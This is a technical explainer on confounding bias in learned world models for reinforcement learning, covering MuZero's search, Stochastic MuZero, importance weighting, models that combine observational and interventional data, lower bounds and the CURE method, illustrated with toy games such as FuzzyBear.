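MuZero's success is harder to explain in games with chance events. Rezende and colleagues examined its search trees on AvoidFuzzyBear and found four features that reduce the harm done by an uncorrected model. They don't report switching the features off one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

MuZero builds its tree one simulation at a time. Each simulation starts at the agent's current position and moves down the tree, always taking the action with the highest score:

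Q(h, a) + c × p(a | h) × √N / (1 + nₐ)

Here Q is the average value found so far after action a, p(a | h) is the learned probability of action a (the prior), N is the number of simulations that have reached this point, and nₐ is the number that took action a. The constant c is about 1.25. The second term is a bonus for actions that the search has tried less often than the prior suggests. When the simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the model predicts its value, and the search includes this value in the averages along the path.

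The first protection is that the value after one action is unbiased. Before a simulation can reach the overrated plan "visit, hug", an earlier one must have evaluated the forest. For an agent that always makes the right choice when it meets a bear, the forest's value is 0.5, which is less than the 0.6 for staying home. This makes the search less likely to go further, but the exploration bonus can outweigh it. If home and forest have equal priors, after 50 simulations the bonus for a forest tried only once is 1.25 × 0.5 × √50 / 2 = 2.2, much larger than the 0.1 difference in value.

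The second protection is the prior. If the agent has learned to stay at home and the prior for the forest is only 0.01, the same bonus is 0.04, and the search doesn't return to the forest. But this helps only an agent that already makes the right choice.

Inside the forest, the prior protects the planner from the overrated action, hugging, only until hugging becomes the most common action. The model has no information about which bear the agent has met, so its prior for hugging equals the share of past visits on which the agent hugged. For a good agent, this is the share of teddies. If 40% of the bears are teddies, the search tries running first and finds a value of 0, so the forest's average falls from 0.4 to 0.2. If 55% are teddies, the search tries hugging first and finds a value of 1.0. The average then rises from 0.55 to 0.775, which makes the forest look better than staying at home.

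The third protection is averaging. The forest's value in the tree is the average over all the simulations that passed through it, including the first, unbiased one. Rezende and colleagues point out that the unbiased value loses its influence only after many simulations, but in a game this small, a few visits can be enough. In the forest with 40% teddies, the average of one visit worth 0.4, one run worth 0 and three hugs worth 1.0 each is 0.68. An expectimax search lacks this protection because it ignores the forest's own value once it has looked beyond the forest. This helps explain why expectimax failed so consistently on this game.

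The fourth protection is the one that helped the uncorrected model in MiniPacman. Its search tree has no chance events, so it can search deeper with the same number of simulations. With two actions, 50 simulations can fill four levels of a tree that branches only on actions (2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30 positions). With a two-valued chance event between actions, they can fill only three (2 + 8 + 32 = 42). A larger search budget cancels this advantage.

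More computing power therefore weakens most of these protections. None of them corrects the model, which still assigns "visit, hug" a value of 1.0.

### Errors on unfamiliar plans

He and colleagues found that the prior also protects MuZero from a different kind of error. They trained 30 agents on each of two small control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. From a sample of states, they compared the model's predicted reward with the real reward for every possible sequence of four actions, or eight in Cart Pole.

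The errors were larger for sequences that the agent was less likely to choose. This pattern seemed to become clearer with training, possibly because the agent's behavior became more predictable. In a second test, the researchers used models from one stage of training to evaluate the same agent's policy at other stages. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors about the better policies that came later, and a planner can't find a better policy if its model doesn't show that the policy is better.

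He and colleagues then tested planning without the prior by giving every action the same probability. They also replaced the value network with random play inside the model, so that the result would depend on the model's predictions. The search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. When they restored the prior and ran enough simulations, planning did better than the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout. In Cart Pole, the model's prediction errors were smaller on the action sequences that the search tried with the prior. The researchers conclude that the prior keeps the search in regions where the model is accurate.

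These errors likely come from too little data on unusual sequences and from inaccuracies that build up over several steps. Confounding isn't needed to explain any of them. All three environments were deterministic and fully observable, so a perfectly trained model would evaluate every sequence correctly.

Unlike missing data, confounding can distort predictions for actions the agent takes often. In the bear game, the uncorrected model can badly overrate hugging even though the agent hugs on half its visits. A prior that favors familiar actions protects well against errors from missing data, but it can lead the planner to an action that the model overrates because of confounding.

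However, Antonoglou, Schrittwieser and colleagues note in *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* (2022) that an environment can be so large and complex that it appears random to an agent with limited capacity. Suppose MuZero's network can't predict where the ball in Breakout will be in five steps. The recorded paddle movements are then a clue to the ball's position, because the agent was watching the ball when it made them. The network could learn to use this clue, and its predictions for planned movements would then be biased in the same way as in the forest example.

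He and colleagues report the size of the errors but not their direction, so we can't tell from their measurements how often this happens or whether the model systematically overrates the movements of a skilled player.

### Stochastic MuZero

Antonoglou's team introduced a version of MuZero for environments with chance events, called Stochastic MuZero. It splits each step of a simulation in two. The first part takes the model state and the action and produces an afterstate, which represents the situation after the action but before the chance event. In backgammon, this is the board after one player has moved and before the other rolls the dice. The second part takes the afterstate and a chance code, and produces the next model state:

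afterstate = φ(h, a)

c ~ p(c | afterstate)

h′ = g(afterstate, c)

The codes get their meaning from training. An encoder network assigns one of 32 codes to the next real observation, and another network learns to predict that code from the afterstate. During planning there is no next observation, so the search draws a code from the predicted distribution. The tree alternates between decision nodes, where the search chooses an action, and chance nodes, where it draws a code. Planners for games of chance still use this kind of tree, for example in *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026).

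Antonoglou and colleagues tested the method on Go, backgammon and 2048, a puzzle game in which the player slides numbered tiles together and a new tile appears at random after each move. In Go, it played as well as standard MuZero. Schrittwieser (2022) adds in a blog post about the work that the model learned to use a single code for Go, which is correct because Go has no chance events.

Schrittwieser reports that Stochastic MuZero strongly outperformed standard MuZero in the game 2048, and also did better than earlier programs that relied on a simulator. *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (Guei, 2022) describes Stochastic MuZero's results as comparable to those of other strong learning programs. Guei's own program, which combines a different learning method with expectimax search, averages 625,377 points.

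Stochastic MuZero beat the backgammon program GNUbg at its Grandmaster setting. According to Schrittwieser, Stochastic MuZero used 1,600 simulations, while GNUbg searches several million positions on average.

The improvement over standard MuZero in 2048 could have two causes. A good player chooses each slide after seeing where the new tile landed, so MuZero's model can treat a planned slide as evidence that a convenient tile appeared. The chance codes remove this bias if they identify the tile, but they also let the planner consider different slides for different tiles. Like the MiniPacman scores, the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

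### Can a chance code replace z?

As with z, the planner draws a chance code after one action and before the next, and the model uses it in all later predictions. But a chance code describes what the agent observed, while z records how the agent chose its action, so Stochastic MuZero can learn from data in which nobody recorded the agent's intentions. The planner can also respond to the observation itself, so with one code for each bear it would find the full value of 0.5 in the forest.

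The code doesn't have to contain everything the policy used. Let s stand for the states that share a code c and a model state h. The predicted outcome y of an action is then

p(y | h, c, a) = Σ_s p(s | h, c, a) p(y | s, a)

The action reveals nothing about which of these states the agent was in if the policy treated them all alike, and what it reveals doesn't matter if the outcome is the same in all of them. The code can therefore leave out a detail that influenced the action, such as the color of the sky, if that detail doesn't affect the outcome. The bias remains if something that affected both the action and the outcome is missing from both the code and the model state.

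Training encourages the code to include such details. In the pseudocode published by Mononofu, the encoder learns from errors in the predicted rewards, values and action probabilities. A code that leaves out something the policy responded to makes the agent's next action harder to predict. Training doesn't guarantee that the code includes everything relevant, though, and a code that misses part of this information can fail in the same way as the cluster index.

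The games in these tests are easy for the encoder because 32 codes are enough to identify every chance event. A roll of two dice has 21 distinct outcomes, and Schrittwieser reports that the model learned to use 21 codes in backgammon. In 2048, the new tile is a 2 or a 4, and at most 15 cells are empty after a slide, so there are at most 30 possible outcomes. Six independent yes-or-no events per step would produce 2⁶ = 64 combinations, and 32 codes would be too few if the policy used all six events and they all affected later rewards.

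### When the policy and the model share a state

Dreamer agents avoid the problem in another way. EPFL's *Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes their type of model as predicting a sequence of latent states, which are compressed internal summaries. The agent learns its policy from these simulated sequences. The policy takes only the latent state as input, both in the real environment and in the model.

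Anything the agent has seen can influence its action only through the latent state, which the model predicts and uses in the next step. The latent state is therefore a backdoor variable by construction. This is the option in which z is the agent state. MuZero's agent also computes a new state from each real observation, but its model cannot simulate that step.

For a single decision, this works even if the latent state is a poor summary. Suppose the latent state identifies the bear correctly 80% of the time, and the agent acts on it but sometimes explores. The model learns that hugging is worth 0.7 when the latent state indicates a teddy and −0.2 when it indicates a grizzly. These values average to 0.25, the true value of hugging every bear.

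Over several steps, the latent state also has to retain relevant information that guided earlier actions. If the agent enters a cave only after seeing a teddy's tracks, and the latent state then loses the information about the tracks, the model will treat being in the cave as a sign that the bear is a teddy. It will then overestimate the value of a policy that enters every cave.

Privileged inputs can break the backdoor condition. These inputs, such as the exact positions of objects in a simulator, are available during training but not to the finished agent. If a teacher with a clear view of the bear chooses the recorded actions, the 80% latent state has the same problem as the cluster index. It describes the bear, but the teacher did not use it to choose the action, so the model overrates hugging.

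Privileged information can cause problems when it directly influences the recorded actions. Designers can safely give it to a separate network that only evaluates actions during training, as long as the policy that collects the data acts on the latent state alone. They can also give it to both the policy and the model, but the agent will then need it after training.

Old recordings can cause the same problem without any privileged input. The network that produces the latent state changes during training, so the agent may have chosen an old action using details that the current latent state no longer contains. If those details also affect the outcome, the old action carries information that the model lacks.

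## What else removes the bias, and what if the data came from someone else?

Researchers had met a version of this bias before 2020, in work on predictive state representations. *Predictive Representations of State* (Littman, Sutton and Singh, 2001) proposed describing an agent's situation by a set of predictions, each giving the probability of certain observations if the agent takes certain actions. In FuzzyBear, one prediction would be the probability of meeting a teddy and receiving a reward of 1 if the agent visits the forest and hugs whatever it meets.

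Bowling, McCracken and colleagues pointed out in *Learning predictive state representations using non-blind policies* (2006) that most methods for learning these predictions required a blind policy, one that chooses actions independently of earlier observations. Counting how often the observations followed the actions gives only the observational conditional. If the behavior policy is right 90% of the time, the estimated probability of meeting a teddy is 0.9 instead of 0.5.

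Bowling's group gave one correction for a known policy and another for an unknown one. If we know the policy, we can divide each matching record by the probability that the policy gave to its actions, considering what the agent had seen:

p(observations | do(actions)) ≈ (1/N) Σ [record matches] / Πₜ π(aₜ | what the agent had seen)

The policy hugs a teddy with probability 0.9, so 450 recorded hugs of teddies count as 450 / 0.9 = 500 out of 1,000 visits, which gives 0.5.

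If we don't know the policy, we can estimate one observation at a time and multiply the estimates. The agent met a teddy on 500 of 1,000 visits and got a reward of 1 all 450 times it hugged one, so the result is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. This works for the same reason that an autoregressive model is causally correct. But the log must contain every observation the policy used, so we lose a partial model's advantage of not having to model them all.

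Bowling and colleagues also computed exploration policies that respond to observations, which needed significantly less data than blind ones. This supports the decision by Rezende's group not to rely on blind policies.

The idea of a partial model also predates 2020. In *Learning to Make Predictions In Partially Observable Environments Without a Generative Model*, Talvitie and Singh (2011) sought models that make only a restricted set of predictions. A planner could use these models directly or combine them into a more complete one. Standard methods for partially observable environments learn a probability distribution over all possible futures, and restricting such a model to a few predictions isn't straightforward. Making fewer predictions simplifies learning, but it doesn't remove the bias from those predictions.

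### Importance weighting

Dividing by the policy's probabilities is a form of importance weighting. Rezende and colleagues discuss it as an alternative to their own method. To predict the outcome y of a planning policy ψ, we give each recorded action x the weight

w(x, z) = ψ(x | z) / p(x | z)

where p is the rule that chose the recorded actions. We then fit a distribution q(y) by maximizing

Σₙ w(xₙ, zₙ) log q(yₙ)

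An action that ψ takes more often than the old rule did therefore counts for more.

Take the plan of hugging every bear, and let the agent choose its action directly from the bear, so that the bear plays the part of z. A hug of a teddy has a weight of 1 / 0.9 = 1.11, a hug of a grizzly has a weight of 1 / 0.1 = 10, and runs have a weight of zero. The average reward over 1,000 visits is

(450 × 1.11 × 1 + 50 × 10 × (−0.5)) / 1,000 = 0.25

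which is correct. For this plan, the log doesn't need to identify the bear. It is enough for the agent to record the probability with which it chose each action, and that is a single number.

The weakness is that 50 hugs of grizzlies carry half of the total weight. If the policy were right 99% of the time, only five hugs would carry that half, with a weight of 100 each, and a chance difference of one or two hugs would change the answer a lot. Statisticians measure this loss of precision by the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw². Here it is 180, so the 1,000 visits give about as precise an estimate as 180 visits by an agent that hugged every bear.

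In a longer plan, the weights multiply. If the plan is to hug a new bear on each of five days, a million five-day records have an effective sample size of only about 190. For a single decision, a corrected partial model depends on rare actions as heavily as importance weighting does, but it can do better on long plans because it learns the effect of each step and combines them. Importance weighting uses only records in which the agent carried out the whole plan.

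Importance weighting also requires a new fit for each plan, because the weights depend on ψ. The fitted q(y) predicts the outcome of only one plan, such as hugging every bear. A planner that compares 1,000 plans would need 1,000 fits before each move, so the method is better suited to checking a few finished policies than to searching for a new one.

### Models that depend on who collected the data

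*Learning Models and Evaluating Policies with Offline Off-Policy Data under Partial Observability* (Chaudhari, Thomas and da Silva, 2023) uses importance weighting for this. Its partial model predicts the next observation and reward from the current observation and action alone. The paper shows that even with unlimited data, such a model generally depends on the policy that collected the data. It connects this to the Lucas critique in economics, according to which a relationship estimated under one government policy may not hold under another.

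In their example, an agent moves up or down and arrives at one of two places that look the same. Going up from there earns 10 if the agent arrived by going up and loses 10 if it arrived by going down. A model trained on data from an agent that always goes up predicts a reward of +10 for going up from either place, while a model trained on data from an agent that goes down and then up predicts −10. Each prediction is correct for the agent that produced the training data but off by 20 for the other agent.

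The behavior policy here uses only the recorded observations. The problem arises because the model has no memory. The first move determined where the agent was, but the model doesn't receive that move as input. A latent state that has lost the information about the bear's tracks causes a similar problem.

To evaluate a new policy ψ, Chaudhari and colleagues weight each recorded step by

ρₜ = Πⱼ ψ(aⱼ | oⱼ) / π(aⱼ | oⱼ)

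where the product runs over all the steps up to t, so that the weights restore the missing history. Suppose the data came from an agent that tossed a coin for every move. An unweighted model averages +10 and −10 and predicts 0 for going up from the ambiguous place. For the policy "down, then up", the records that follow this path have a weight of 1 / (0.5 × 0.5) = 4 and the others have a weight of zero, so the weighted model predicts −10.

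As the data grow, the weighted model converges to the one that ψ's own data would have produced, and its estimate of ψ's total reward converges to the true value. This requires the data to cover the actions ψ might take, so records from an agent that always went up couldn't be reweighted to evaluate a policy that starts by going down.

Chaudhari's team tested the method on a small graph problem, a pole-balancing task without velocity readings, and simplified versions of the Atari games Asterix and Breakout. In most tests, more data made the weighted model more accurate but did not remove an error in the unweighted model. Limiting the largest weights often helped, even in Asterix, where an episode lasts about 100 steps.

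Such limits reduce noise but reintroduce some bias. If we cap the weights in the forest at 5 and divide by the total weight, as Chaudhari and colleagues do, the estimated value of hugging every bear is (500 − 125) / (500 + 250) = 0.5, twice the true value.

### Combining recordings with a few experiments

Importance weighting works on another system's data if its operator can supply the action probabilities. A human driver can't supply them, and may also have acted on things that no sensor recorded.

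Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, argue that causal models are most useful for data that someone else collected. They say that when an agent learns from its own interaction, conditional probabilities are already causal. That is true if the model receives everything the agent used to choose its actions. An uncorrected partial model discards some of that information, so the claim doesn't hold for it even when the data are the agent's own.

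*Using Confounded Data in Latent Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Gasse, Grasset and colleagues, 2023) combines recordings of someone else's behavior with a smaller amount of the learner's own experience. The same group set out the method in *Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data* (2021), with the example of a robot car that learns from human drivers. The drivers brake when they see a pedestrian about to cross, but the car's camera has a narrower view and captures the pedestrian only afterwards. In the recordings, braking is therefore followed by a person appearing in front of the car, so a robot trained to avoid collisions might learn never to brake.

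Their main example is a door with two buttons and a light. The light is red 60% of the time and green otherwise. Button A opens the door when the light is red, and button B opens it when the light is green. The learner is color-blind, so its best choice is A, which works 60% of the time, compared with 40% for B. It watches someone who can see the light and who presses A with probability 0.9 when the light is red and 0.4 when it is green:

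| Light | Button | Share of attempts | Door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | A | 54% | Opens |
| Red | B | 6% | Stays shut |
| Green | A | 16% | Stays shut |
| Green | B | 24% | Opens |

In the recordings, A opens the door in 54 of 70 attempts (77%) and B in 24 of 30 (80%). A learner that copied these frequencies into its model would press B.

The method by Gasse and colleagues fits one model to both sources of data and labels each record with its source. The model contains a hidden variable u, which in this example can represent the light. For one step, it assigns these probabilities:

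recordings: p(a, y) = Σ_u p(u) π(a | u) p(y | u, a)

own experience: p(y | a) = Σ_u p(u) p(y | u, a)

The distribution of u and the effect of each button, p(y | u, a), are the same in both lines. Only the rule for choosing the button differs. The learner can't see the light, so its choices don't depend on u. Training therefore has to find a hidden variable that fits both the recordings and the learner's own experiments. The model uses the second line for planning.

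This assumes that the two sources come from the same environment and that u can take at least as many values as the real hidden state. The demonstrator doesn't have to be skilled or share the learner's goal. Under these assumptions, Gasse and colleagues prove that the combined data lead to the right model. They acknowledge that recordings alone generally don't determine it, so the learner still needs to run its own experiments.

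What unlimited recordings do provide is a range. For a single step,

p(a, y) ≤ p(y | do(a)) ≤ p(a, y) + 1 − p(a)

The probability is at its lower limit if action a would never have led to y in the cases where the demonstrator did something else, and at its upper limit if it always would have. The range is 0.54 to 0.84 (0.54 + 0.30) for button A and 0.24 to 0.94 for button B. These ranges overlap, so we can't tell which button is better just by watching the demonstrator.

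But a range can correct the estimates from an unlucky experiment. Suppose the learner presses each button ten times, and each button opens the door five times. Both estimates are 0.5, which is below the possible range for A. The learner therefore raises A's estimate to 0.54, leaves B's at 0.5, and correctly prefers A.

For a longer sequence of actions, the width of the range is one minus the probability that the demonstrator takes all of them. With five steps and a probability of 0.5 at each, the width is 1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.97, so the recordings hardly constrain the probability of any particular result. The guarantee that recordings help is therefore weak for long plans.

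Gasse's team tested the method on the door and on the tiger problem, a standard puzzle in which an agent listens for a tiger before opening one of two doors. They used 512 recordings of a good but imperfect demonstrator, and varied how much experience the learner collected by acting at random. They compared their method with a model that ignored the recordings and one that treated them as the learner's own data. Their method needed the least experience to approach the true probabilities, and planning with its model earned more reward. It did at least as well as the alternatives when the demonstrator was perfect, always wrong, random or strongly biased.

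Both are toy problems, and the model's hidden variable had only 32 possible values. *Causal Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Observational Data* (2022) lists small state spaces as an assumption of this method. For large, continuous environments, it proposes corrections that don't require learning a hidden-variable model. Gasse and colleagues themselves call the need to learn such a model a limitation.

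If the expert who provided the data can be consulted, there may be a simpler way to remove the bias. Gasse and colleagues describe earlier work by Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl in which the learner can ask, before acting, what the expert would do in its place. The answer serves as a backdoor variable. In the forest example, the recordings would show how well the expert's hugs turn out, so the learner would only have to find out what happens when it hugs a bear that the expert would run from.

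### Settling for a lower bound

When the learner can neither experiment nor ask, it can still choose the action with the highest guaranteed value. The range of 0.175 to 0.925 for hugging every bear came from the same reasoning as the range for the buttons. A cautious planner would use the lower end, 0.175, and stay at home if that were worth 0.6. It would also stay at home if that were worth only 0.2, even though hugging every bear is really worth 0.25.

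Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extend this to long tasks. Let L(s, a) be a lower bound on the value of action a in state s, γ the discount applied to later rewards and r_min the lowest possible reward. Then

L(s, a) = p(a | s) [r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) max_a′ L(s′, a′)] + (1 − p(a | s)) [r_min + γ min_s′ max_a′ L(s′, a′)]

Here p(a | s) is how often the demonstrator took action a in state s. The first bracket uses the recorded rewards and next states. The second covers the cases where the demonstrator acted differently, and uses the lowest reward followed by the worst next state.

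Their example is the video game Pong, with a demonstrator that sees the whole screen and a learner that can't see the opponent. The demonstrator hits the ball toward the center only when the opponent is stuck in a corner, so the recordings make shots to the center look better than they are. Standard learning programs trained on these recordings failed to find an effective policy. A network trained with the lower bound learned to aim for the corners, which the game's built-in opponent couldn't reach, and played about as well as the demonstrator.

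Li, Zhang and Bareinboim report that their method also beat the standard one in each of the twelve Atari games they modified in this way. Their method learns action values directly, without a world model, and its bounds are pessimistic about actions the demonstrator rarely took. If the demonstrator takes an action 10% of the time, the worst case has 90% of the weight in the bound on that action's value.

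Another way to do without experiments is to assume more about the hidden cause. Li, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Causal World Models by Unsupervised Deconfounding of Physical Dynamics*, estimate fixed but invisible quantities, such as mass and friction, from recordings of moving objects. Their proof assumes that these quantities account for all the confounding and that the estimates converge to the true values. They study confounding between successive physical states and ask what would happen if someone moved or removed an object. Their results therefore don't show that the approach would correct for a demonstrator's choices.

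### What no amount of watching can determine

Yang Yu's *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, published in August 2026, sets out when recordings are enough to predict an action's effect. Let H be the history available to the learner, A the action and Y the outcome. The recorded p(Y | H, A) equals p(Y | H, do(A)) under consistency, conditional exchangeability and coverage. Yu gives separate counterexamples to show that recordings can be insufficient when the demonstrator never tries an action, or when it tries both actions but chooses between them using information missing from H.

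Yu then calculates how much a learner can lose by relying on recordings alone. The demonstrator has two actions and always takes action 0. Two environments are possible:

| Environment | Reward for action 0 | Reward for action 1 |
|---|---|---|
| M₊ | 0.5 | 1 |
| M₋ | 0.5 | 0 |

Both environments produce the same recordings, in which action 0 earns 0.5 every time. A learner that has only these recordings must therefore behave the same way in both. Let p be the probability that it takes action 1. Its regret is the difference between the best reward and its average reward. In M₊ the best reward is 1 and the learner earns 0.5 + 0.5p on average, so its regret is 0.5(1 − p). In M₋ the best reward is 0.5 and the learner earns 0.5(1 − p) on average, so its regret is 0.5p.

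Raising p reduces one regret and increases the other. The larger regret is smallest at p = 0.5, where both are 0.25. Every learner that relies on the recordings alone therefore has a regret of at least 0.25 in one of the environments. A learner that copies the demonstrator has p = 0, and its regret in M₊ is 0.5. But if a learner can try action 1 once, the reward of either 1 or 0 identifies the environment, and the learner can always choose the better action from then on.

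This construction depends on an action that nobody tried, so the theorem by itself concerns missing coverage, not confounding. Confounding causes a similar loss in the two forests that produce identical records, even though the agent hugged on half its visits. Hugging every bear is worth 0.25 in one forest and 0.85 in the other, while staying at home is worth 0.6 in both. If a learner must commit to a plan before leaving home, and chooses "visit, hug" with probability p and otherwise stays at home, its regret is 0.35p in the first forest and 0.25(1 − p) in the second. Its worst-case regret is lowest at p ≈ 0.42, where it is about 0.15 in both forests.

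One experiment isn't enough, because a single hug can give 1 or −0.5 in either forest. But suppose the learner hugs 25 bears regardless of what it sees, and keeps visiting the forest only if at least 19 were teddies. It will then make the right choice more than 99% of the time in either forest, which it couldn't do from even a million recordings.

Yu's main subject is a kind of robot controller called a world-action model, which predicts what will happen next, often as a video, and then infers the action that goes with that future. If such a model learns perfectly from demonstrations and samples from its predictions, it chooses each action with probability

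Σ_y p(y | H) p(a | H, y) = p(a | H)

The controller therefore takes each action as often as the demonstrator did in that situation, just like a controller that copies actions directly. Predicting the future may still make training easier, but under these ideal conditions it doesn't lead to better decisions than the demonstrator's. A planner with a correct world model can improve on the demonstrator because it compares the results of different actions.

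The two parts of a world-action model can also be rearranged into a prediction of outcomes from actions:

p(y | H, a) = p(y | H) p(a | H, y) / p(a | H)

The result is the observational conditional, so in the forest it would overrate hugging just as an uncorrected partial model does. Yu recommends testing such systems by comparing their predictions for several actions from the same state and checking whether choosing between those predictions improves results. The analysis assumes unlimited data and perfect training, so it doesn't show how large the differences would be between real robots.

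### What each remedy requires

| Remedy | What the log must contain | Knowledge or control of the behavior policy | New experiments | Main cost or further assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind policy | Actions and outcomes | Control | All the data come from one | Very slow exploration |
| Predicting one observation at a time | Everything the policy used | None | None | A full model of those observations |
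| Importance weighting | Actions, outcomes and action probabilities | Knowledge | None | A new fit for each plan, and high variance |
| Corrected partial model | Actions, outcomes and z | Control | Random exploration while collecting data | A planner limited to policies that use z |
| Hidden-variable model | Actions, outcomes and the source of each record | None for the recordings | Some | The same environment in both sources, and enough hidden values |
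| Lower bound | States, actions and rewards | None | None | A known lowest reward, and pessimistic values |

All the remedies except the blind policy and the hidden-variable model need coverage, though the lower bound can still be used without it and is just weaker. The hidden-variable model can get its coverage from the learner's own experiments.

For an agent's own data, the corrected partial model suits a planner best, because one trained model can evaluate many plans. Importance weighting is easier to add if the designers only want to check a few policies, since action probabilities take little space to store. Designers who log both the probabilities and z can use either method later.

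When the data came from someone else, the choice of method depends mostly on whether the learner can act. If it can, even a few actions chosen without the demonstrator's hidden information are valuable, and the recordings reduce how many it needs. Otherwise, it has to accept a bound or make an assumption about the hidden cause that it can't check against the recordings.

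## Do the errors of recent world models come from confounding or from missing data?

Confounding is only one possible reason that an agent receives less reward from a plan than its world model predicted. The data may contain too few examples of the planned actions. Or the model may be fairly accurate overall, but the planner may have picked the plan whose reward the model overestimates most.

### Three faults in the same forest

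In the FuzzyBear records with q = 0.9, the agent hugged on 500 of 1,000 visits, and the uncorrected model valued hugging at 0.85 instead of 0.25. The records contained plenty of hugs, so the error came from the agent's reason for hugging rather than from missing data.

Now suppose the agent chooses without looking at the bear, and hugs on only 4 visits in 1,000. This removes the confounding, but the model has four hugs to learn from. There is a 5/16 chance that at least three of those bears were teddies, in which case the average recorded reward is 0.625 or 1. Both are higher than the 0.6 for staying home, so a planner using this model would leave home because of a lucky sample.

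For the third fault, suppose there are 100 routes through the forest, each with a true value of 0.5. The model's predictions have random errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1, so they are as likely to be too low as too high. But the planner leaves home for the route with the highest predicted value, and that prediction will be about 0.75 on average. With 1,000 routes, it rises to 0.82. Researchers call this selection of overestimated routes model exploitation.

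Three comparisons with new data tell the faults apart:

| Fault | New records in which the agent chose the action itself | Random plans, carried out whatever the agent sees | The planner's favorite plan, carried out the same way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounding | Prediction correct | Prediction wrong, even for common actions | Usually too high |
| Missing data | Wrong for rare actions | Wrong for rare actions | Often too high |
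| Exploitation | Correct on average | Correct on average | Too high |

Only the middle comparison distinguishes a confounded model from an accurate one, and there the confounding reduces the agent's reward. A larger log also helps tell confounding from missing data. With 100,000 visits, the log of the agent that hugs blindly would contain about 400 hugs, and the estimate from them would normally fall within 0.08 of the true 0.25, while the confounded estimate would stay at 0.85.

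The faults can also occur together, since a planner will exploit an error whatever its source.

### Actions that are rare in the data

*Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) studies video-generating world models whose training data contain few examples of the actions the planner needs. Its method, CURE (certify, upweight, rollout and explore), estimates whether the data can support a decision and, if they can't, chooses a remedy.

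The planner looks at a scene x and picks one action. The model generates a video of the result, and û(x, a) is the average score of such videos for action a. For a planning policy ψ, the regret in real scores, averaged over scenes, has an upper limit:

regret(ψ) ≤ ε ‖α* − α_ψ‖ + E[û(x, a*) − û(x, ψ)]

Here a* is the best action and û(x, ψ) is the average predicted score of the planner's choices. The number ε is the model's error on the training data, excluding any error shared by all actions in a scene, since that can't change the choice. The weight α_ψ(x, a) = ψ(a | x) / π(a | x) is the planner's probability of taking an action divided by the behavior policy's, and α* is the same ratio for a planner that always takes the best action. The double bars stand for the root mean square over the training data. The weights are large when the planner picks actions that are rare in that data, so even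 a small model error can allow a large regret.

Nobody knows a* in advance, so Kim and colleagues compare the planner with each fixed action b instead:

Cert_b = E[û(x, ψ) − û(x, b)] − ε̂ ‖α_b − α_ψ‖

This is the planner's predicted advantage over b, minus an allowance for model error and limited data. The model passes if the result is above a small negative tolerance for every b.

Suppose the planner can take action A or B and always takes A, and the estimated error ε̂ is 0.05. If the behavior policy took A with probability p, the allowance is 0.05 × √(1/p + 1/(1 − p)). The model has to predict that A is better by 0.10 when p = 50%, and by 0.71 when p = 0.5%.

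If the model fails, CURE can retrain it with each example weighted by ν(a | x) / π(a | x), where ν gives every action the same probability. Rare actions then count as much as common ones, except where a cap limits the weights. Unlike the importance weights used to evaluate a single policy, these weights don't depend on the plan, so one model can serve many plans. A further step, retargeting, replaces ν with the planner's own action probabilities, which makes the model most accurate for the actions the planner takes. Neither step can help with actions that are almost absent from the data, so CURE collects new recordings for those.

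Kim's group tested this on a simulated ball kicked through gusts of wind, a simulated robot arm, and Language-Table, a task in which a robot pushes blocks around a table. They made non-default actions rare by having the behavior policy depart from a default action in 25%, 5% or 0.5% of the recordings. They scaled regret so that it is 0 for the best available action and 1 for a random one.

In the Language-Table simulation, 22% of decisions passed the certificate. Their average regret was 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest. On the arm's block-pushing task, the figures were 0.07 and 0.38. The quality of the generated video did not identify the low-regret decisions. When the researchers picked the same share of Language-Table decisions by a standard measure of image quality, those decisions had a regret of 0.49, compared with 0.26 for the others.

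The remedies worked where the theory predicts they should. At 5% departures, reweighting reduced the Language-Table regret from 0.25 to 0.17, and retargeting reduced it to 0.14. At 0.5%, regret stayed at 0.72 or 0.73 for all the models. Adding 300 recordings of the missing actions reduced it to 0.29. Over four tasks, CURE reduced regret from 0.69 to 0.39 at the lowest coverage, but only from 0.13 to 0.11 at the highest.

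So rare actions are enough to produce bad plans, and when they do, methods that address the rarity help. But the researchers deliberately made those actions rare, so we can't infer from the results how often rarity causes bad plans in ordinary data.

They also provide no evidence about hidden causes. Kim and colleagues assume that the observational and interventional conditionals agree. The certificate depends on this assumption because it estimates ε by comparing predictions with held-out recordings from the same source. If we treat "visit and hug" and "stay at home" in AvoidFuzzyBear as two single actions, the uncorrected model predicts 0.85 for the visit. The held-out records also average 0.85, so the estimated error is zero. The certificate is then 0.85 − 0.6 = 0.25, and the decision passes even though the real difference is 0.25 − 0.6 = −0.35.

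### Models that ignore the action

Missing data can also produce a model whose predictions hardly depend on the action. Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, explain this by averaging over the behavior policy:

p(s′ | s) = Σ_a π(a | s) p(s′ | s, a)

If the agent nearly always took the same action in state s, this average predicts the next state s′ almost as well as a formula that uses the action. Training then does little to teach the network what the other actions do. The corrected model in the 3D maze had the same problem once its agent almost never turned the wrong way.

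Confounding does nearly the opposite in the forest. At q = 0.9, the true values are 0.25 for hugging and 0 for running. A model that ignored the action would predict 0.425 for both, so it would miss the effect of hugging. The confounded model predicts 0.85 and 0, which makes the effect more than three times its true size.

Nam's group built eight new tasks from four common ones to test how well models handle unusual combinations of states and actions. In Push-T, for example, an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target, so in the training data it usually moves toward the block when it is far away. In the new task Avoid-T, the agent must avoid the block. Every position and every action in Avoid-T also occurs in the Push-T data, but many of the combinations are rare there.

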